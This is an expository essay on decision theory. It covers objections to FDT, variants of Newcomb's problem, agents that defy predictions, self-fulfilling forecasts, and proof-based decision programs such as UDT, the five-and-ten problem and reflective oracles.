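Some critics would reject FDT even if its suppositions were clear. Schwarz imagines a man who knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So FDT tells him to have children, while a causal agent has none and lives happily.

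A reader of Schwarz's post replied that the two men face different problems. The causal agent chooses between a good life and a bad one, while the follower of FDT chooses between a bad life and probably no life. The same inequality appears in the simulation game, where taking both boxes is worth $1,001,000 to one player and $1,000 to another. Other readers objected that the father can't have faced exactly the same choice unless his own father had too, and so on back through every generation. Schwarz answered that the man needs only some reason to believe his father faced the same choice. But the weaker that reason is, the less his own existence counts in favour of having children.

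Schwarz also imagines a blackmailer who demands $1 to keep a ruinous secret. She is extremely reliable at predicting who will pay, and you will never be in this situation again. He thinks you would be insane to refuse, since she is already blackmailing you. If exposure would cost you $1,000,000, FDT recommends refusing only if she wrongly targets fewer than one in a million of the people who would refuse. Schwarz accepts this, but says refusing is still absurd when she is that accurate.

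Schwarz and the defenders of FDT measure success differently. The defenders compare people's average results, including how often blackmailers leave them alone. Schwarz compares how well people do once they are in a given situation, however they got there. He grants that selfish FDT agents might do better over a lifetime in a world like ours, but he would rather build a causal agent proud enough to ruin both parties rather than submit to blackmail. That agent would also deter blackmailers, but only because its designer changed what it wants.

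MacAskill's version of the complaint is harsher. You must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left-hand box is free but contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb there because she predicted that you would take the right-hand box, and she left a note explaining this. If she had predicted that you would take the left-hand box, she would have put nothing in it. She is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases, and nobody will ever predict your behaviour again.

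An FDT agent takes the left-hand box. If her algorithm returns "left", the predictor will almost certainly have foreseen it and put no bomb in that box, so she saves $100. The policy is worth the risk unless avoiding death by the bomb is worth more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars to her. MacAskill objects that she no longer faces a risk, because she can see the bomb. He holds that when you know exactly what each option will bring, you should take the better one.

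Defenders answer that he has picked the one case in a trillion trillion where the policy fails, as if he were calling airline passengers foolish because their plane crashed. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the passengers didn't know about the crash when they boarded. A closer parallel is a person who has already benefited from making a promise and would now suffer terribly by keeping it. Many people think that keeping a promise can be rational when it does them little harm, but few would burn to death to save $100 in cases they know they aren't in. The predictor's note says that the agent will take the right-hand box, so she proves it wrong by taking the left-hand one, which kills her.

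## Trying to prove a prediction about yourself wrong

The agent in MacAskill's story does not care whether the predictor's note is true. Other agents try to make a prediction false because they expect to profit or because they dislike being predictable.

### Passing for a one-boxer

In Newcomb's problem, proving the prediction wrong would gain you an extra $1,000. You would convince the predictor that you will take only box B, wait until she has filled it, and then take both boxes for $1,001,000. You could do this without lying, by sincerely resolving to take only box B and changing your mind once the money is in place.

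Under TDT, you should reject this plan if the predictor models your whole decision. She responds to your decision-type, and Yudkowsky explains in a footnote that he means the act you finally perform, not any resolution you make, or pretend to make, beforehand. If you resolve to take one box and then take both, you count as someone who takes both, and she will probably have left box B empty.

You might try to separate the decision from the act by deciding to take one box and then taking both. Yudkowsky allows for this only when you have no control over it. If a brain seizure sometimes makes an agent do something she didn't decide to do, he treats the seizure as a chance event that comes after the decision, but a planned change of mind is part of the decision.

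A long record of taking one box doesn't help either, if the predictor doesn't rely on it. Yudkowsky imagines a predictor who is right 90% of the time about every player, whatever the player did in earlier rounds. Suppose you take only box B five times and then take both boxes. Before your sixth choice, an onlooker should expect box B to be full. Once you take both, the onlooker should think box B is 90% likely to be empty, regardless of your first five choices.

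The plan can work if the predictor sees only your reputation. Suppose she fills box B in the first round, and in each later round if you took only B in the round before. Over five rounds, you can take only B four times and then take both boxes, for a total of $5,001,000. Timeless and causal agents both do this, because the contents of the last box depend only on the agent's earlier choices. Yudkowsky calls such problems action-determined, and TDT and CDT agree on them.

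Trying to prove the prediction wrong can also work if the predictor sees only an earlier version of you. Suppose she scans your brain at 7 a.m. and fills box B if she finds a resolution to take only that box, without checking whether you will keep it. At 8 a.m. the contents don't depend on what you now decide, so you should take both boxes. But the scan is hard to pass if you understand the game at 7 a.m., because you know you will take both boxes an hour later, and it's difficult to resolve sincerely to do something you know you won't do. You could pass if you hadn't yet heard of the game, or if you were wrong about what you would do.

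Most real predictors would fall somewhere in between. Say that the predictor always finds your resolution, and has a probability *s* of also noticing that you will drop it. Keeping the resolution is worth $1,000,000, and dropping it is worth

(1 − *s*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

The plan therefore makes money only if *s* is below 0.1%. If she notices one such player in a hundred, the plan loses $9,000 on average.

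The philosopher Derek Parfit described a more natural case, which Yudkowsky adapts. Your car breaks down in the desert, and the only other driver is selfish. Taking you home would cost him $20 in food and petrol, so he will do it only if he expects you to pay him $100 when you arrive. You would like to convince him that you will pay, then keep the $100. If your life is worth $1,000,000 to you, and he always rescues people who will pay, the deception is worth trying only if it lowers your chance of rescue by less than one in ten thousand. Yudkowsky likes to imagine the driver as Paul Ekman, a psychologist who spent decades learning to read tiny facial movements.

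A driver who knew you could control your face completely would ignore it. A better trick would be to believe that you will pay, and then not pay. Yudkowsky concedes that Gloria's method doesn't cover this, because the driver is responding to what you believe about yourself as well as to what you will do. But he adds that if people could give themselves such false beliefs, a wise driver would look for other evidence.

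### Boxes you can see into

All these plans depend on misleading a predictor who doesn't reveal her forecast. If you can see the forecast, you can do the opposite without needing to mislead her.

Gibbard and Harper described a version of Newcomb's problem in which the player opens box B before deciding whether to take the thousand dollars as well. Of a million players, 1% have found a million dollars in the box, and only 100 of those 10,000 went on to take the thousand. Gibbard and Harper thought it absurd to leave the thousand. These players already have the million, so both causal and evidential reasoning favour taking the extra money. Yudkowsky, who calls this the Transparent Newcomb's Problem, answers that the people who would leave the thousand are the ones who find the million. Anyone who could choose in advance how to respond would choose to leave the thousand.

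Suppose both boxes are glass, and the predictor fills box B if and only if she predicts that you will take it alone. You can now respond differently to a full box and an empty one, which gives you four possible policies.

| If B is full, you take | If B is empty, you take | The prediction is correct if B is |
|---|---|---|
| only B | only B | full |
| both | both | empty |
| only B | both | full or empty |
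| both | only B | neither |

The player in the last row behaves like the girl who takes whichever flavor her mother doesn't name. If the predictor fills the box, he takes both boxes. If she leaves it empty, he takes only the empty box. Her prediction is wrong either way, though he gets nothing in the second case.

One response is that the problem is ill-posed for this player. It stipulates that the predictor is right about everybody, but nobody who has to show him the forecast could be right about him. If he plays, the stipulation is false, and we can't blame his decision theory for that. I think this response is correct, but it leaves a gap in a timeless agent's calculation. The agent needs a payoff for each policy, and the policy of defying the forecast has none. The agent might fill the gap by supposing that the predictor refuses to play with people like him to protect her record, in which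 case the policy is worth $0.

The other response is to specify what the predictor does in terms of how the player would react to seeing the box full or empty, as Gary Drescher did in *Good and Real* (2006). His predictor simulates the player looking at a full box B, and fills the real one only if the simulated player takes B alone. The contrary player's simulation takes both boxes, so the real box B is empty, and he takes only box B. This doesn't refute the predictor, who correctly predicted what he would do if the box were full.

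What the simulated player sees matters a great deal. The predictor could instead simulate him looking at an empty box, and fill the real box only if he would take B alone.

| Policy | She simulates you seeing a full box | She simulates you seeing an empty box |
|---|---|---|
| Only B, whatever you see | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Both, whatever you see | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Only B if it is full, both if it is empty | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
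| Both if B is full, only B if it is empty | $0 | $1,001,000 |

With Drescher's predictor, a timeless agent leaves the thousand when she sees the million. She may as well plan to take both boxes if B is empty, since this gets her $1,000 if the predictor has made a mistake. With the other predictor, she adopts the contrary policy purely because it earns the most. If she thinks the two predictors are equally likely, she does best to take only B whatever she sees, because that always pays $1,000,000, while each mixed policy averages $500,500.

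To reach these answers, she has to compare whole policies, but the 2010 rule has her compare outputs of the computation she is running now, after she has looked. If she sees a million dollars in the box and supposes that her output is "both", she must also suppose that the box is empty. Yudkowsky supports leaving the thousand by asking what an agent would want to have chosen beforehand, an argument he makes before introducing TDT's diagrams. Updateless decision theory, a close relative of TDT, avoids the difficulty by ranking policies before the agent considers what she has seen.

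### Why you may be unable to announce a true forecast

Philosophers have argued about contrary agents since the 1960s as a puzzle about determinism, mostly without mentioning Newcomb's problem. If the laws of nature and the present state of the world determine which ice cream the girl will take, someone who knew enough could work it out and, it seems, tell her.

The philosopher Michael Scriven, in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), argued that nobody could predict a person determined to avoid prediction. In his version, the predictor announces nothing, but the avoider has the same information and powers of calculation, so he works out the prediction himself and does something else. Scriven concluded that the information must imply either a false prediction or none.

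A year later, Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, objected that this argument tacitly assumes that the predictor and the avoider can both have enough time to finish their calculations. Each has to work through the other's reasoning, so the more calculation one does, the more the other needs to do. If the predictor needs a second more than the avoider, and the avoider needs a second more than the predictor, then no two amounts of time are enough for both, and at least one of them must act before he has finished.

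Announcing the forecast removes this race. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, imagine a voter in a referendum whose options are 0 and 1. At a fixed time before the vote, a predictor must write *P*, her prediction of the vote *A*, on a slip of paper. She succeeds if *P* = *A*. But the voter reads the slip and always does the opposite, so *A* = not-*P*. To succeed, she would have to solve

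*P* = not-*P*

which has no solution. A faster computer doesn't help her, and neither does more knowledge of the voter.

All of this is determined. Suppose the predictor writes 0 by default when she can't find a solution. The voter then votes 1. Anyone who knows the arrangement can foresee this, including the predictor, who could write "1" in a notebook that the voter will never see. But if she wrote it on the slip, he would vote 0.

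Determinism guarantees that only one course of events can follow from a given starting point. The predictor writes 0 and the voter votes 1 from one starting point, while she writes 1 and he votes 0 from another. Both histories obey the laws, and her prediction is wrong in both. An announced prediction is true only if it matches the behavior it produces, and determinism doesn't require that match.

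Rummens and Cuypers make the same point by counting equations. Let *U* be the initial state of the universe. The laws fix both what the predictor writes, *P* = *g*(*U*), and how the voter votes, *A* = *h*(*U*). Somebody outside the universe can make a separate prediction, *P*\*, and adding *P*\* = *A* gives three equations for three unknowns. The predictor inside needs *P* = *A*, which is a third equation for two unknowns that the laws have already fixed, so it may hold but isn't guaranteed to. According to Rummens and Cuypers, Scriven overlooked this difference. The information implies how the voter will vote, although the predictor can't use it to write a correct slip.

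Contrariness doesn't require free will, or even a mind. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a red lamp and a green one. If you feed it the prediction that it will flash green, it flashes red, and the other way round. Anyone with a little skill in electronics could build it. (A program can also defy a proof about its own output, as the next section explains.)

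Ismael worries that a perfect forecaster connected to such a box would resemble a time traveller who tries to kill his own grandfather, because information that settles the future would reach a device built to change it. She answers in part that nobody inside the universe could have that information. However much you know about the past, something you don't know about could still change the result, so you would also need to know that you had left nothing out. Relativity makes this harder, because some influences that will reach the box tomorrow start too far away for any signal from them to have reached you today.

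That is a good reason to doubt that perfect forecasters exist, but the girl's mother would have the same difficulty even if she were one. As Ismael also points out, the announcement is one of the causes of the choice. Likewise, you can't calculate what the box will do without taking into account the prediction you are about to give it.

Seeing the future directly would be no better than calculating it. In *Decision and Foreknowledge*, Gallow considers an oracle whose beliefs about the future are caused by the future events themselves, perhaps because she is a time traveller. If this oracle tells the girl that she will take strawberry ice cream, the girl takes lemon, so the oracle cannot have seen her take strawberry.

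An oracle can, however, tell a contrary person something true about her choice as long as it doesn't help her avoid that choice. In one of Gallow's cases, Santa has left two presents, one containing a toy and the other a lump of coal. You are going to put a sticker on one of them, and the oracle tells you that the present with the sticker will contain the toy. You might want to prove her wrong by putting the sticker on the coal, but she hasn't told you which present that is. Similarly, the girl's mother can truthfully tell her that the slip hidden in her pocket names the flavor she will take.

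The theories also differ on where to put the sticker. An evidential agent puts it on his own present, because doing so lets him be sure he will get the toy. Gallow argues that a causal agent has no reason to prefer either present, since Santa has already packed them and the sticker doesn't move the toy. A timeless agent should have no preference either, because Santa wasn't predicting her and so where the toy is doesn't depend on her computation. If she puts the sticker on her own present and it contains coal, the oracle will have announced coal.

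*Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) denies that the paradox has any bearing on whether deterministic systems are predictable. This is right if a system counts as predictable whenever someone could predict it without announcing the prediction, and Rummens and Cuypers would agree. The distinction between secret and announced forecasts matters only when the announcement noticeably affects the outcome. An astronomer can publish a forecast of Jupiter's position because doing so has almost no effect on the planet's orbit. Published forecasts of elections and share prices can change the outcome because voters and investors read them.

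### Forecasts that survive publication

Most people are less contrary than the girl. Hearing that others expect them to do something may make them somewhat less likely to do it, or somewhat more. Rummens and Cuypers cover all such reactions by writing the act as a function of the announcement, *A* = *f*(*P*), so a true announcement must satisfy *P* = *f*(*P*). This equation has no solution for a contrary person, while every announcement is a solution for a fatalist, who does whatever he hears that he will do. Rummens and Cuypers regard solvable cases as exceptional.

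A public forecast of a number can be correct even if people react to it. In 1954, Herbert Simon, writing about elections, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about economic forecasts, showed that a correct forecast exists under fairly mild conditions, mainly that people's behavior changes continuously with the forecast, without sudden jumps.

Suppose you announce that somebody will vote with probability *x*, and let *r*(*x*) be the probability that he votes after hearing it. The forecast is self-fulfilling if

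*r*(*x*) = *x*

Suppose a mildly contrary voter votes with probability *r*(*x*) = 0.8 − 0.4*x* when you announce a forecast of *x*. If you announce 80%, the probability that he votes falls to 0.8 − 0.32 = 48%, so the forecast is much too high. If you announce 48% instead, the probability rises to 60.8%. The forecast that stays correct once you announce it satisfies *x* = 0.8 − 0.4*x*, which gives *x* = 0.8/1.4, or about 57.1%. If you announce that to many voters like him, about 57.1% of them will vote.

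With this voter, you could also find the answer by trial and error. Each correction leaves you on the other side of 57.1%, but only 40% as far away, so the announcements run 80%, 48%, 60.8%, 55.7%, 57.7% and so on. A stronger reaction can defeat this method. If *r*(*x*) = 1 − *x*, announcing 80% produces 20% and announcing 20% produces 80%, so you can keep correcting yourself forever, even though announcing 50% would have been right.

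Continuity is enough because *r*(*x*) is a probability, so *r*(0) is at least 0 and *r*(1) is at most 1. As the announcement *x* rises from 0 to 1, *r*(*x*) starts at or above *x* and ends at or below it. If it never jumps, it must equal *x* somewhere. When a forecast consists of several numbers, such as the vote shares of several parties, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some forecast matches the result of announcing it, again provided that the result varies continuously with the forecast.

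The strict contrarian can avoid a self-fulfilling forecast because his response is discontinuous. He is certain to vote if you announce less than 50% and certain to stay at home if you announce more, so *r*(*x*) drops from 1 to 0 at one half. A forecast of 30% is therefore too low, and one of 70% is too high. A forecast of 50% is correct only if he responds to it by tossing a fair coin to decide whether to vote. If he instead always votes, always stays at home, or uses a coin that sends him to vote 70% of the time, no forecast is correct.

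Perhaps nobody's behavior really jumps, and his probability of voting falls steeply but smoothly, from 1 when he hears 49% to 0 when he hears 51%. Then 50% is self-fulfilling, as the theorem guarantees. But if you announce 50.1%, he votes with probability 45%, and if you announce 50.5%, he votes with probability 25%. A small mistake about him gives the forecaster a large error in predicting what he does, so it doesn't help her much that a correct forecast exists.

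A crowd of strict contrarians can be easier to forecast than a single one. Suppose each voter supports a candidate only if the candidate's forecast vote share is below the voter's personal limit, and these limits are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. If you publish a forecast of *x*, the voters with limits above *x* support the candidate, and they make up 1 − *x* of the electorate. Each voter switches abruptly at their limit, but the total changes smoothly with *x*, and a forecast of 50% comes true.

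When people follow a forecast instead of resisting it, more than one forecast may be correct. With *r*(*x*) = 3*x*² − 2*x*³, for example, announcements of 0%, 50% and 100% are all self-fulfilling. If you announce 60%, the result is 64.8%, and repeated corrections will move the forecast towards 100%. A forecaster who knows this can choose which of the three comes true. The player who takes only B when it is full and both boxes when it is empty gives Newcomb's predictor the same freedom, since the predictor will be right either way. Ismael describes an extreme case in which you ask an oracle what answer it is about to display, and any answer it displays is correct.

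### Deciding after you hear the forecast

Suppose a forecaster finds a self-fulfilling forecast that you will almost certainly take a particular job, and tells you. You might think that you have nothing left to decide. This would be especially a problem for a timeless agent, who can weigh impossible outputs only because she doesn't yet know which one is real.

Hieronymi argues in *Prediction and Decision* (2026) that you can be certain what you will do and still have to decide to do it. For example, a friend who knows you well tells you that you will adopt a child, and you believe her. You haven't decided yet, because you don't see the reasons the way she thinks you will. Over the following weeks you come to see them that way and make up your mind. You never have to doubt your friend, and if anything you become more impressed with her.

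Hieronymi distinguishes an outcome that is certain from one that your decisions can't affect. If you have a genetic condition with a 30% chance of becoming fatal and you can't change that chance, the outcome is uncertain, but you have no decision to make about it. The predicted adoption is certain, but it will happen only because you decide to adopt. Someone who believed the forecast and just waited for a child to arrive would have misunderstood why it was true.

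This removes part of the timeless agent's problem. But Hieronymi also thinks that you can decide to tell the truth without seriously imagining a future in which you lie, much as you can settle that two times two is four without imagining that it isn't. A timeless agent can't leave the alternative so vague, because she has to give it a value. If you tell her that she will take only box B, she still has to work out that B would have been empty if she had taken both.

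An agent who refused to value anything she had been told she wouldn't do would become a fatalist, and anyone she trusted could steer her. If they told her that she would take both of Newcomb's boxes, she would take both and get $1,000. To avoid this, she has to calculate what each choice would bring as she would have if no one had told her the prediction. If she does this and a stranger tells her that she is about to take both boxes, she will take only one, even though she has no wish to prove him wrong.

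## Programs that try to predict one another

A program that has a copy of the predictor's code can act contrary to a prediction that nobody has announced, because it can run that code on itself to compute the prediction.

### A program that does the opposite

Suppose the guard has a program called Predict, which supposedly reads the code of any other program and works out whether that program will return "east" or "west". A burglar with a copy of Predict could write the following program and leave by whichever exit it returns.

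```
program Contrary:
    forecast = Predict(code of Contrary)
    if forecast is "east":
        return "west"
    otherwise:
        return "east"
```

Contrary can refer to its own code because a programmer can always write a program so that it obtains its own description, as the logician Stephen Kleene proved.

If Predict returns "east" for Contrary, then Contrary returns "west", and the other way round. The only other possibility is that Predict runs forever, in which case Contrary does too and the burglar never leaves. So no program can correctly predict every program. Alan Turing used an argument of this kind in 1936 to prove that no program can work out, for every program, whether it will ever stop.

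Contrary can still be predicted. If Predict returns "east" for it, a different predictor that returns "west" is right, and the burglar would have to write a new program to defeat that one. He also needs the predictor's code, so a guard who keeps his method secret is safe from this trick.

The burglar needs enough time as well. Suppose he must leave after a million steps of calculation, and goes east if Contrary hasn't finished by then. Predict, which needs three million steps, simulates Contrary's million steps, finds that the burglar will run out of time and go east, and returns "east". He would have gone west if he had seen that answer, but he left before it was ready. If Predict instead had to finish within 100,000 steps, Contrary could run it to the end and prove it wrong every time. Whichever program has more time succeeds here, and Lewis and Richardson pointed out that Scriven's predictor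 and avoider can't both have time to finish.

### Two programs that simulate each other

Suppose two programs play matching pennies, and each has the other's code. Each could run the other program to see which side it will show, then choose the best reply. But if both do this, the first must simulate the second simulating the first, and so on without end. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) compare this to a scene in *The Princess Bride* in which Vizzini tries to work out which of two cups his opponent has poisoned by considering what the opponent thinks Vizzini will think.

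The programs would also run forever in a friendly version of the game, in which both win if the pennies match. Both could correctly expect heads there, but neither program would reach that conclusion by simulating the other in full, though a cleverer method might. No method can work in ordinary matching pennies, because, as *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) argues, no pair of definite forecasts is correct. If the player who wants a match shows heads and her opponent foresees it, he shows tails. But if she foresees that, she shows tails too, so his forecast was wrong.

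Unlimited computing time doesn't solve this problem, and neither does a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any ordinary program will ever stop. A program with a halting oracle can predict ordinary programs but not, in general, other programs that have one. The economist Ken Binmore, whom Fallenstein and colleagues quote, concluded that a machine can predict its opponents perfectly only if it isn't also playing against them.

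A program with much more time than its opponent can still win every round. If one program can run for a thousand steps and the other for a million, the first has to give up simulating the second and make a choice, and the second can find out what that choice is. The first can protect itself by choosing at random with a seed that its opponent doesn't have.

### When the agent can simulate the predictor

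An agent with more computing power than its opponent wins at matching pennies, but having more than the predictor in Newcomb's problem can cost the agent a million dollars. Decision theorists call this version of Newcomb's problem "agent simulates predictor".

The predictor has time for only a million steps, while the agent has time for a trillion. The agent's program simulates the predictor to find out what she put in box B, then makes whichever choice pays more given those contents. The predictor can't run this program to the end, but she can read it and reason about it. Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whatever is in box B, so she concludes that the agent will take both and leaves B empty. The agent's simulation correctly shows that B is empty, and the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000. A slower agent that couldn't run the simulation, and took only B because the predictor could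 follow its reasoning, would get $1,000,000.

By simulating the predictor, the agent learns what is in box B before choosing, as if the box were glass. It would get the million if it took only B whatever the simulation showed, but the 2010 rule has the same difficulty recommending this as it does when the boxes really are glass. Updateless decision theory (UDT) handles glass boxes by having the agent set aside what it has seen. Here the agent would also have to set aside what it has worked out by simulating the predictor. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of obstacles to a theory of agents that are part of the world they act on, lists this extension of UDT as an open problem called "logical updatelessness".

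The agent could decline to run the simulation, but that would be a mistake if the predictor based her forecast only on nationality, because the agent could then safely take both boxes. So before it looks at the result, the agent has to work out whether her forecast depends on how it will use it.

### The number game

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes another game in which the better predictor does worse. A person plays against a program that follows UDT and can simulate the person completely. Each writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, both get nothing.

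The person doesn't know how UDT works, but has heard that it is very good at predicting people. He reasons that if he writes 9, the program will predict this and write 1, because any higher number would leave it with nothing.

| The person writes | The program's best reply | The person gets | The program gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | $9 | $1 |
| 7 | 3 | $7 | $3 |
| 5 | 5 | $5 | $5 |
| 1 | 9 | $1 | $9 |

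He writes 9 and the program writes 1, so the weaker reasoner gets nine tenths of the money. He doesn't write 10 because he couldn't count on the program to write 0 when it would get nothing no matter what it wrote.

Being able to predict the person hurts the program only because he knows about it and chooses his number accordingly. If he thought the program couldn't predict him, he might have written 5. But once he has written 9, a program that couldn't predict him might write 5 and get nothing. In matching pennies, the better predictor has no such disadvantage, because a player gains nothing by letting the opponent foresee her move.

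The program could refuse to give way and always write 5. Suppose a fraction *f* of people would expect this and write 5 themselves, while everyone else would still write 9. Refusing then earns the program 5*f* dollars on average, and giving way earns it $1, so it should refuse if *f* is more than a fifth. If people have only heard that the program predicts well, and would write 9 whatever its policy, refusing costs it a dollar. This is similar to deciding whether to pay a blackmailer, since refusing helps only if it changes what people expect.

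Two copies of a timeless agent would do better against each other. Each knows that the other will write the same number, and 5 is the highest number that both can write and still be paid.

### Choosing by proof

The program in the number game follows a version of UDT that chooses by searching for proofs. It starts from two pieces of code, one for the agent and one for the whole environment, including the agent and anybody who is predicting it. It takes the possible outcomes in order, from best to worst. For each outcome it goes through the available policies, looking for a proof of the statement

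if the agent returns this policy, the environment produces this outcome

It returns the first policy for which it finds such a proof. The proofs must follow from Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers.

This method fills one gap in TDT, which needs somebody to draw the diagram linking the agent to her predictors. In Newcomb's problem, if the predictor runs the agent's code, the agent's program can prove that returning "only B" leads to a full box. The program has to trace its connection to the predictor as part of the proof, wherever the predictor is in the environment.

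The method also has serious limits. The program would need a halting oracle to determine when no proof exists, so Soares and Fallenstein offer the method as a definition of a good choice rather than a program to run. The method needs a definite outcome for each policy, so it doesn't handle chance well. The axioms may be too weak to provide the right proofs when other agents are searching for proofs about what this program will do.

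A more basic difficulty comes from the word "if". In ordinary logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. So "if I take the $10, I will get nothing" is true for anyone who doesn't take the $10.

This causes trouble in the five-and-ten problem, which is about as easy as a choice can be. An agent may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and wants as much money as possible. In the version that *Embedded Agency* describes, the agent is a program that searches for a proof that taking the $5 pays more than taking the $10. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. One would expect it never to find such a proof. But consider the following statement, *P*:

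if the program takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0

The argument for *P* has four steps.

1. Suppose that *P* has a proof.
2. The program's search will find the proof, and the program will take the $5.
3. The program then gets $5, so the first half of *P* is true. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half is true as well.
4. Therefore, if *P* has a proof, *P* is true.

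The program's axioms are strong enough to prove the statement in step 4. The logician Martin Löb published a proof in 1955 that if such a set of axioms proves "if *P* has a proof, *P* is true", then it also proves *P*. So *P* has a proof, and a program that searches for long enough will find it and take the $5. More computation won't correct the mistake, because the program never takes the $10 and so gets no data on what that choice pays.

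Searching for short proofs first helps in this simple case because the program can quickly prove that taking the $10 yields $10. In a more complicated environment, that proof gets longer, while the spurious one may stay short.

Leaving the agent slightly unsure of what it will do doesn't reliably help either. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that nearly always goes left and knows it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It expects going right to turn out terribly, because it would then be malfunctioning. If that is why it goes left, it may be avoiding a perfectly good path.

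### Playing chicken

A rule called "playing chicken" prevents the error in the five-and-ten problem. Before the program compares its options, it checks whether it can prove that it won't take a particular option. If it can, it immediately takes that option.

```
for each option:
    if there is a proof that I will not take it:
        take it immediately
compare the options by what I can prove about them
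take the best
```

The name comes from the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Here the program threatens to make its own axioms contradict each other. If the axioms proved that it wouldn't take the $10, it would take the $10. The axioms can prove the result of any calculation that finishes, so they would also prove that it took the $10. Therefore, if the axioms are consistent, no proof that it won't take the $10 exists, and the program never has to act on one.

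This blocks the spurious proof. The axioms easily prove that if the program takes the $10, it gets $10. If they also proved that if it takes the $10, it gets $0, they would prove that taking the $10 implies 10 = 0. They would then prove that the program won't take the $10, and we have just seen that they can't. So the axioms don't prove *P*, and the program compares the two bills correctly and takes the $10. A program that can search only up to some length must search for longer proofs in the chicken step than in the comparison, because the proof that it won't take the $10 is longer than the spurious proof it is built from.

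Soares and Fallenstein's version of UDT has this protection without a separate rule. If the axioms proved that the program wouldn't return some policy, they would also prove that if it did return that policy, the best outcome on the list would follow, since anything follows from a false condition. The program would then return that policy, which would contradict the proof.

The rule also helps ensure that the agent doesn't yet know what she will decide, which TDT assumes. A program that plays chicken can't prove from its own axioms what it will do before it decides. Unlike the girl with the ice cream, it isn't designed to be unpredictable. Anyone who assumes that the axioms are consistent can prove that it will take the $10. That proof doesn't trigger the rule, because the program's axioms don't include the assumption that they are consistent.

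But the rule gives the program a strange idea of what would happen if it chose differently. Once it has proved that the $10 pays more, it could take the $5 only if it had found a proof that it wouldn't. That could happen only if its axioms were inconsistent, so when it considers taking the $5, it is in effect considering a world in which arithmetic is inconsistent. This does no harm when the $5 bill is still worth $5 in that world.

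It does harm if something else depends on whether arithmetic is consistent. Suppose the program can cross a bridge to collect $10 or stay where it is and get nothing. If the program crosses and its axioms are inconsistent, a troll will destroy the bridge and the program will lose $10. The axioms are consistent, so the bridge is safe, but the program still doesn't cross.

To see why, suppose the program could prove that crossing loses $10. It would then cross only if it had also proved that it wouldn't cross, or proved something else that contradicted its earlier results. Either proof would mean that the axioms were inconsistent, so the troll would destroy the bridge and crossing would lose $10. The statement "crossing loses $10" is therefore true if it has a proof, and by Löb's theorem it has one. Like the agent that avoids the right-hand path, the program evaluates crossing by what would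 happen if it crossed because of a malfunction.

The protection also doesn't cover other programs that UDT evaluates. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always returns "Low", in an environment that pays 3 for "High", 2 for "Medium" and 1 for "Low". The axioms prove that this program doesn't return "Medium", so they also prove that if it did, it would get 3. UDT may therefore pick "Medium" as the program's best policy. They ask whether it makes sense to say what such a program would get if it returned "High", and whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count as an agent.

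### An oracle that answers at random

Fallenstein and colleagues avoid the contradictions by having the predictor sometimes answer at random. Their reflective oracle is an imaginary device that any program can consult. You give it the code of a program *M* and a probability *p*, and ask whether *M* returns 1 with probability greater than *p*. *M* may also consult the oracle, even about itself. For programs that are certain to finish with a 0 or a 1, the oracle must follow these rules:

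- if the probability is greater than *p*, it answers yes
- if the probability is less than *p*, it answers no
- if the probability is exactly *p*, it may answer either way, at random

Suppose Contrary asks the oracle whether Contrary is more likely than not to go east, then goes west if the answer is yes and east if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability *x*, Contrary goes east with probability 1 − *x*. If *x* were less than ½, Contrary would be more likely than not to go east, so the oracle would have to answer yes every time, making *x* equal to 1. If *x* were more than ½, the oracle would have to answer no every time, making *x* equal to 0. Only *x* = ½ is consistent, so the oracle answers at random and Contrary goes each way half the time.

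Unlike the strict contrarian voter, Contrary doesn't have to toss its own coin for a forecast to be correct, because the oracle provides the randomness. Contrary can't defeat the oracle by asking the same question twice, since the oracle draws each answer independently. If Contrary instead asks whether it goes east with probability greater than 70%, the oracle answers yes 30% of the time and Contrary goes east the other 70%. Fallenstein and colleagues use a relative of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to prove that one oracle can follow the rules for all such programs at once.

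With this oracle, two programs can play matching pennies without simulating each other. Count a win as 1 and a loss as 0, and let *y* be the probability that the second player shows heads. The first player, who wants the pennies to match, wins with probability *y* if she shows heads and 1 − *y* if she shows tails. She asks the oracle about a small program that returns 1 with probability

(value of heads − value of tails + 1) / 2

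which here equals *y*. If the oracle answers that this is greater than ½, she shows heads, and otherwise she shows tails. The second player asks a similar question about her, but wants the pennies to differ.

If *y* were above ½, she would always show heads, so he would always show tails and *y* would be 0. If *y* were below ½, she would always show tails, so he would always show heads and *y* would be 1. So *y* must be ½, and by the same reasoning she shows heads half the time too. Each player can find out the other's probabilities but can't foresee which answer the oracle will give the other, so the oracle's answers serve as a private source of randomness for each player.

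These probabilities form the game's Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only her own. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents who choose this way always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium of a game there is a reflective oracle that produces it. The number game has several equilibria, including 9 and 1, 5 and 5, and 1 and 9. Which player gets the larger share therefore depends on the oracle they consult, and the weaker reasoner no longer has an automatic advantage.

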